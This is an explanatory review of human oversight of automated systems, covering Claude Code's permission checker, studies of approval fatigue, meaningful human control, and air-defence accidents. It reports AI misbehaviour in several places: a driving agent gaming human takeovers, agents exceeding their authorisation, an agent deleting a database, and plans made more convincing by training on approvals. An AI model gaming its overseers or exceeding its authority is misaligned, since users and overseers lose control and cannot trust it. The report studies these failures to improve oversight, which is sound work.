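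These experiments give some support to the idea that the more an operator corrects a system, the closer it gets to what the operator wants. This depends on the corrections being consistent and right, and on the system learning their purpose.

Corrections can conflict. Under the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, if one person lowers the mug and another raises it by the same amount, the weight on height returns to its starting value and neither gets what they want. TellOnce revises or replaces an old rule when new feedback contradicts it, which makes sense if one person has changed their mind but not if two people disagree. Ignoring some of the feedback may discourage people from giving more. Kulesza and colleagues cite research in which people stopped giving feedback to a learning thermostat that seemed to disregard it.

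Corrections can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated household agent that can accept a correction, reject it, ask the user or go and look. Suppose a user says that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, and the agent considers this 50% likely. If the penalty for a wrong decision is 1, accepting or rejecting the claim has an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent looks. In a test of 340 scenarios without human participants, a version that also used knowledge of where objects are usually kept made four errors. This approach works for facts that the agent can inspect, but the agent can't find out what the operator wants by looking.

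Finally, a system can learn to satisfy whoever is checking it. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a driving agent trained with human takeovers, but without a penalty for causing them, learned to head straight for the edge of the road because the human would step in and drive well. It succeeded in only 2% of tests. A penalty for takeovers removes that incentive, but it could also teach the agent to avoid takeovers by making mistakes that the human doesn't notice. The explicit checks in TellOnce carry a similar risk if an agent can pass them without doing what the user meant. *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase. To find out why corrections have become rarer, someone has to inspect a sample of the work that nobody corrected.

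## Approval prompts and the limits of human attention

Vetoes, takeovers and corrections all depend on the operator paying attention when a system goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes it harder for operators of industrial plants and aircraft to stay attentive. People who approve an AI agent's actions face much the same problem.

### Bainbridge's ironies

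Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can of the operators' work and leave them the rest, which is mostly watching the equipment and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that people are bad at watching for rare faults, and that automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

She cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

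Taking over requires skills that fade without use. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would have none. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to a sudden failure does not have that time. The failure may also call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

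When a computer makes better decisions than the people checking it, they can't verify its decisions as fast as it makes them, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

With approval prompts, the system pauses for approval, so an operator may not need to watch it constantly. But the operator may then face hundreds of similar prompts, almost all of which should be approved.

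### Missing a danger and choosing to accept it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. It can affect someone's first decision with a system, whereas approval fatigue builds up with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving.

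Someone who approves a dangerous action may have missed the danger, or may have seen it and accepted the risk. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight, which can separate these two explanations. Sensitivity (d′) has the same formula as in the drone experiments, but compares the shares of dangerous and safe actions that a person refuses. The threshold is how suspicious the person must be to refuse an action.

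Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Equally attentive, but reluctant to refuse | 16% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| Not reading the prompts | 16% | 16% | 0 |

The last two reviewers let through the same share of dangerous actions, so the catch rate alone can't distinguish them, but they need different help. Telling the reluctant reviewer to refuse when in doubt might work. The same instruction would only make the other reviewer refuse more actions at random, and fewer prompts or a rest would be more useful.

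### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before it ran commands or modified files. In its auto mode, a separate language model checks actions that could do harm. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. When the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

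Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that compared the check with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

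The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither caught 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
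| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would stop 943 of the commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed (13.6%), but they refused 6. Perhaps some commands were harder for both to recognise. A second reviewer who tends to miss the same things as the first adds less than their own catch rate suggests. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes, even where the law requires a human overseer.

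The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

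### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The raw counts are useful, but someone else should repeat the experiment. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects. Unlike a developer who could lose a month of work, they may reasonably have assumed that nothing important could break, and some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway.

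The most important missing figure is how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which people refuse Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, their d′ was about 0.8, a weak ability to recognise danger, but if they refused 13.6%, their d′ was zero. The experiment's results don't show which is true, or whether the decline over a session came from lower sensitivity or a higher threshold.

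Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this experiment either. An earlier version, which Anthropic tested on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far.

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used requests that deliberately left some limits unstated. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 that stayed within it. The checks in two other products missed 80% and 93% of the actions that exceeded authorisation.

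Most of these mistakes were hard to avoid, because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In a repeat of the original test, Claude Code's check missed 16 of the 24 unauthorised actions (67%). When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the miss rate on the same actions fell to 8%, and the false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. An automated check may be very good at recognising commands that almost anyone would forbid and still fail to identify what a particular user would allow.

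Yang and colleagues also show that a catch rate can mislead. When they gave Claude Code's check a stronger model, it missed only one of the 24 unauthorised actions, compared with ten in a rerun with the usual model. But the stronger model had declined to answer in every case that reached the check's more careful second stage, and the software treats no answer as a block. The check was therefore blocking more actions without getting better at identifying which ones the user had authorised. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

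People can also do better than Anthropic's testers did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, averages that correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. The task was much easier than spotting one bad command in a long session, because there were few prompts, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

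Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. If so, designers should ask people to judge an agent's overall plan rather than most of its individual commands.

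But a refusal rate doesn't measure attention. If 3% of commands deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer will refuse 3%. Plans also give people more to disagree about, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. Refusing one may just be the normal way to ask for a revision. People may also request plans mainly for work they care about.

Approval requests also differ in how much information they give. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, while the typical prompt shows a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Users' review of actions contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study.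 In 80 of them users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same mistake in either a plan or a command, equally often and with the same amount of explanation, but none of these studies did this.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have presented a sensible plan to fix its login problem, and the plan would not have shown which volume the agent would delete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. These points could include approving a plan and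 approving an irreversible deletion.

People's answers are also easy to misread. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. They also want interfaces to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. A developer who refuses a deletion may want to keep that one file, or may not want the agent to delete anything, and a simple "no" doesn't distinguish the two.

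### The case for automated checks

The best argument for letting software handle routine approvals is that people often wouldn't review them carefully anyway. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that nearly half of command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. For people who would otherwise have no check, an imperfect automated one is a clear improvement. It isn't subject to fatigue, and it leaves people more attention for the few decisions that need them. Bainbridge herself thought machines had to monitor for unlikely faults because people can't.

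Evidence from real use provides some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, these were not random samples, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode has spread quickly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

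That recommendation raises Bainbridge's problem again. If the check handles nearly every decision, the people who review the rest will have little recent experience of what the agent normally does. Someone also still has to specify what the user wants. Stated limits worked very well in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, but the researchers had derived them from the correct answers.

Ordinary users may not write such limits. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When they were then asked about excessive actions, they approved 133 of 199. Overall, the share of excessive behaviour they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. Yan added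 participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

### The case for rebuilding human judgement

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same failures but draw a different conclusion. They argue that overseeing an AI agent requires attention, knowledge of the work and independent judgement, and that long use of automation weakens all three. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If people approve carelessly because the interface wears them out, removing them from oversight treats a problem caused by the interface as a fixed human limitation.

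They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate systems using people's approval. Tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce agents whose plans are more convincing and harder to question, which would make approval even less informative. They predict this but don't show that it has happened. An automated check wouldn't by itself prevent it.

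Their remedies include:

- having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- grouping related actions so that people can review a finished piece of work at once;
- planting known errors, called canaries, to test whether overseers are still catching them;
- moving people between tasks, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

The last of these closely resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

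Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people learned to use search engines sensibly and might adapt to agents too. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations will be enough. They reply that tired people may not read explanations, and that no display can fix a job with too many approvals. A third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training that depends on people's preferences inherits people's weaknesses, because people often prefer agreeable and confident answers.

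The argument is stronger on momentary fatigue than on lasting loss of skill, where it relies partly on users' own reports and on research into other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. The paper also acknowledges that people may dislike interfaces that make them think harder, and that measuring an overseer's attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

An experiment with 36 programmers suggests that more checking won't necessarily help. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave them code from an agent that was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but this produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and they misread the evidence in five of those.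 As in the trace studies, confidence didn't indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained.

However, participants improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done, fixing 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Practice may explain part of this, but the improvement fits the idea that people can learn to oversee an agent if they find out what they missed, which approval prompts rarely show them.

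The same experiment suggests that an occasional canary, or planted error, may not keep anyone alert for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Canaries are probably more useful for measuring how often people catch errors. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary, and a company could run the same test on its own staff, as long as it also counted how often they refused safe actions. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people straight after each test that the error was planted might reduce that risk.

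The two positions overlap in practice, because Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies. They differ on whether people will still do their part of the job well, without added support, once software handles the routine part. Bainbridge's argument suggests that they won't.

### Eight tutors over three months

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week the tutors read at least five conversations and commented on how the chatbot should have behaved. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

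In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, message students, and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the chatbot's instructions.

Choosing which conversations to read made the work more interesting for the tutors, and sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one said they felt more competent than before. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, because the chatbot's behaviour had changed only once in response.

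The tutors also still lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone with the authority to decide how the chatbot should behave has to do so. Until that happens, nobody can say how many errors the tutors are missing, because what counts as an error is unsettled.

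The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers studied the quality of the work, not how many of the chatbot's mistakes the tutors caught. More satisfying work may keep overseers attentive for longer, but this study didn't test that.

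## Meaningful human control and what an interface contributes to it

Someone who approves all of an AI agent's requests without reading them is formally in charge of the agent but hardly controls it. This person lacks what people in the debate about autonomous weapons call meaningful human control. Control is meaningful in this sense if it makes the system's actions respond to human reasons and makes it fair to hold a person responsible for them.

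### Where the phrase came from

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase then spread through talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe the demand that all weapons remain under such control as a point of "overwhelming consensus".

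That consensus was partly an agreement on wording. Puscas notes that "control" is more precise than the older idea of keeping a person "in the loop", and that "meaningful" adds a requirement about quality. But agreeing on the phrase "meaningful human control" did not settle what would count as meaningful or which legal rules would follow from it.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. On that theory, people have the kind of control that makes them responsible for an action if the action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines acting together, and arrived at two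 conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

Suppose an automatic gun defends a ship, and the commander wants it to destroy incoming missiles but spare airliners. The gun meets the tracking condition if it would hold fire were the approaching object an airliner. It meets the tracing condition if someone understands when the gun might confuse the two and will answer for the mistake if it does.

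| Invented case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The gun reliably spares airliners, and a trained commander answers for its use | Yes | Yes |
| The gun reliably spares airliners, but nobody knows its limits any more | Yes | No |
| The gun can't recognise airliners, and a commander who knows this switches it on anyway | No | Yes |
| The gun can't recognise airliners, and an untrained sailor approves each shot from a screen that shows only a dot | No | No |

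Meaningful control is different from having a person press the button. The sailor decides every shot, yet the gun fails both tests, while a gun that reliably avoids hitting airliners can pass both with nobody watching when it fires. Meaningful control also differs from having someone to blame, because a commander who knowingly switches on an undiscriminating gun is responsible for the result without having meaningful control.

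The definition is still hard to apply. It doesn't settle whose reasons count when the commander, the law and the people nearby want different things, or how reliably a system must respond, since no gun recognises airliners perfectly. In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2023), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make it more practical with four properties for designers to aim at:

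1. People have specified the situations in which the system may operate, including the morally difficult ones.
2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other.
3. Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify.
4. The system's actions have explicit links to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

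An interface contributes most directly to the second property. It also affects the third, because operators can't exercise their authority if their equipment doesn't let them.

### The argument for interfaces

Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* summarises a talk in which Dickow says that controlling a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) takes an understanding of the situation and the option to intervene at any time. Adding the role of the interface gives a short argument:

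1. To control a system while it operates, a person needs timely knowledge of what is happening and the power to change what the system does.
2. An operator gets this knowledge and power only through an interface.
3. Therefore an adequate interface is necessary for control while the system operates.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it covers only control during operation. Several governments think people can exercise most of the control that matters before the system starts operating.

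### Control in advance

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three practical measures for controlling autonomous weapons (SIPRI 2020, as listed by Puscas). The first limits the weapon itself, for example by restricting the types of target it may attack. The second limits where people use it. The third is interaction between people and the weapon during use, and it is the only one that requires a live interface.

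Suppose the commander sets the ship's gun to fire only at objects within three kilometres that are moving faster than 300 metres per second, and only for the next ten minutes. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so the gun won't fire at it even if the whole crew is asleep. The settings won't stop the gun from firing at a friendly fighter that flies faster than the limit.

Delegates argued about whether people must be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation in the final round of expert talks, held in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript, Singapore's delegate objects to a proposal to require this, because air defence threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. The delegate adds that constant control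 would contradict the idea of autonomy. Israel's delegate objects that the phrase "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous supervision, when people might exercise their judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate.

The ICRC partly agreed. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Bangladesh's delegate warned that allowing "indirect" control could make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

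These points weaken the first premise as a claim about control in general, but not as a claim about control during operation. A person can control a system's effects without following it moment by moment if its limits are tight and the surroundings don't change much. But the limits depend on assumptions that can go out of date. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while but that returns to civilian use before the strike. A target list loaded into a weapon that morning would not reflect the change. Puscas argues that interfaces matter in such cases, when other forms of control fail or the plan no longer fits the situation. The case for relying on advance limits alone gets weaker the longer a weapon operates and the larger and busier the area is.

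Control in advance usually involves an interface too. Someone has to enter the gun's speed limit, and a confusing settings page can leave the wrong limit in force for the whole operation. The founder of PocketOS had this kind of problem when he created an access token without realising it could delete databases.

### Knowledge that doesn't come from the screen

The second premise is too strong. Operators know much of what they need before they look at a display. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of a targeting decision, besides the ability to abort. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They also need to understand the situation and be able to question the system's choices instead of trusting it too much.

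The first of these comes mainly from training, since a display rarely shows how its own classifications tend to be wrong. Knowledge of the situation can come from a radio call or a list of civilian flights. The opportunity to question a target depends on how much time the operator has and whether superiors will accept a delay. Just Security therefore treats control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators. Designers make the judgements about the interface, so some of the people who determine what an operator can control may never see the weapon in use.

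Modern weapons also make it harder to speak of a single interface. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor finds a possible target, another component confirms it and a third attacks it. The components' roles may change with the circumstances. An operator with a clear view of the launcher might be unable to see where the identification came from.

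The corrected premise is that an operator out of direct contact with a machine needs an interface to learn its *present* state and to change what it does. This is much harder to dispute. An interface is therefore necessary for control during operation when the operator lacks direct contact.

A good interface is not sufficient on its own. The operator also needs enough time to act before the harm becomes irreversible, and must be paying attention, which many testers in Anthropic's approval experiment probably weren't. Training and authority matter too. If neither the system nor an operator looking at the available pictures can tell a soldier from a civilian, the operator won't know when to use a stop control, however reliable it is.

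More information can't make up for all of this. According to Puscas, dashboards that show part of an AI system's reasoning are important, but they make the operator's job more complex and could compromise control. This fits the mixed results of the transparency experiments.

### The moral crumple zone

An interface can also make it easier to blame the operator without giving the operator more control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators made serious mistakes in a control room that misled them.

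A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. It gave the safety driver an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. The driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and might have seen Herzberg in time if they had been watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis to hold Uber criminally liable. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

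The driver was partly responsible, since watching the road was the whole job. But the company was also responsible, because it had designed a job in which someone watched a car that rarely needed help, and had given the car no way to alert that person early.

Elish argues that an operator who had a screen and a button was not necessarily in control. This does not dispute that interfaces are necessary. An approval button is especially open to misuse because each click records that a named person agreed. The tracing condition gives some protection because it depends on whether that person understood the system, and the third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gives more. If a person had two seconds and no useful information, the responsibility should lie mostly with whoever created that situation.

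### Iran Air 655

Air defence is a good test because militaries have used highly automated systems for decades. Bode and Watts report that at least 89 militaries operate air-defence systems. They catalogued 28 of these systems and studied four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft.

USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but the captain, not the system, decided to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship launched its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

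Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small separate display, and operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Under pressure, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

The crew also had misleading evidence about the airliner's identity. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio signal with a code, and some codes are for military use. An operator had picked up a military code and associated it with the airliner. The code probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground at the airport, because the operator had left the system set to receive signals from there after the airliner took off. The crew had a schedule of civilian flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

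The crew clearly lacked situational understanding, one of Bode and Watts's conditions. They also misunderstood the equipment, at least in the case of the transponder reading. The captain did have the power to hold fire, and warned the aircraft by radio several times but got no answer.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing is fairly straightforward, because a trained officer made the decision and knew it was his. Tracking failed, because the captain would presumably not have fired on an aircraft he knew to be an airliner, so what happened didn't respond to his reasons. A better altitude display would have prevented one important mistake, and the investigation recommended changes to the displays. But a better display might not have saved the airliner, since the crew had already reported the aircraft as a fighter and expected an attack.

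### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American system that intercepts aircraft and missiles, relies much more on automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without hurting anyone.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them. Their system received no reply from the Tornado's transponder, which had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had little access to wider information about friendly flights. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. They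 had completed their training, but it had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

The second was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous-weapons policy, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed what appeared to be a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for a launch. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. This resembles the mode errors in aircraft cockpits.

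A crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and the machine fired at the Hornet without a separate approval. The approval step didn't save the Tornado, because the crew had almost nothing to compare the machine's classification with. All three of Bode and Watts's conditions failed in that case, since the crew didn't know enough about the system's tendency to misclassify aircraft, lacked a good picture of the airspace, and had little opportunity to question what the screen showed. The ability to abort also failed to protect the Hornet, because nobody realised there was a launch to abort.

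In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that crews had learned to trust the system's software, which was designed to cope with heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missile attacks, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights.

To see why that ratio matters, suppose the Patriot recognises every real missile and misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. This error rate is invented, and the calculation treats every flight as if it came within range. The screen would show 9 real missiles and about 4 friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, so 31% of the "missiles" would be friendly. In a war with 900 missile attacks and the same number of flights, the share would be under 0.5%. The display would look the same in both wars, but trusting it would be reasonable only in the second.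 An operator can learn the difference only from training or from the wider organisation.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and said this would require changes to the software and training as well as the displays.

Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that as militaries automate more of the work, operators move from active control to passive supervision and end up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have few decisions left to make, but those are hard and must be made quickly. Bode and Watts also argue that militaries have come to accept this reduced role as normal without ever openly deciding that it was acceptable, and that this could undermine new rules.

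The failures support the claim about the operator's job, which is close to Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants. They are weaker evidence about air defence in general, because Bode and Watts chose their four detailed cases on the basis that something had gone wrong. Those cases can't show how often operators stop a mistaken engagement. Automation also wasn't always the main problem, as the *Vincennes* case shows.

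### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies to civilian systems and excludes military ones. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. It explicitly mentions "human-machine interface tools". The people in charge of oversight must be able to, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

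- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore sets separate requirements for the interface and for the person overseeing the system.

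These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. The law firm Morais Leitão (2026) reports that the regulation postpones key obligations for high-risk systems. The European Commission originally proposed that they start no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

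The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be understandable to trained operators and give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" judgement could mean deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden or very heavy attacks. That exemption covers situations much like the ones the Patriot was built for, though exempt systems must still meet the directive's interface requirements.

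The difference between judgement and control also matters in diplomacy. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American negotiators refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that the stricter wording isn't required by existing law and could restrict legitimate military capabilities. The American phrase describes the attitude of the person deciding, but it doesn't by itself require that the person be able to see what the weapon is doing or stop it.

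### What the United Nations has agreed so far

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report listing possible elements of an international instrument. On 21 November, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed.

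An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers directly to the interface. Its accountability provisions call for states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", along with guidance and training. Other provisions call for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks, for measures against automation bias, and for either a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a mechanism by which it disables itself. A weapon that disables itself after an hour could meet that last requirement without giving an operator any way to stop it sooner.

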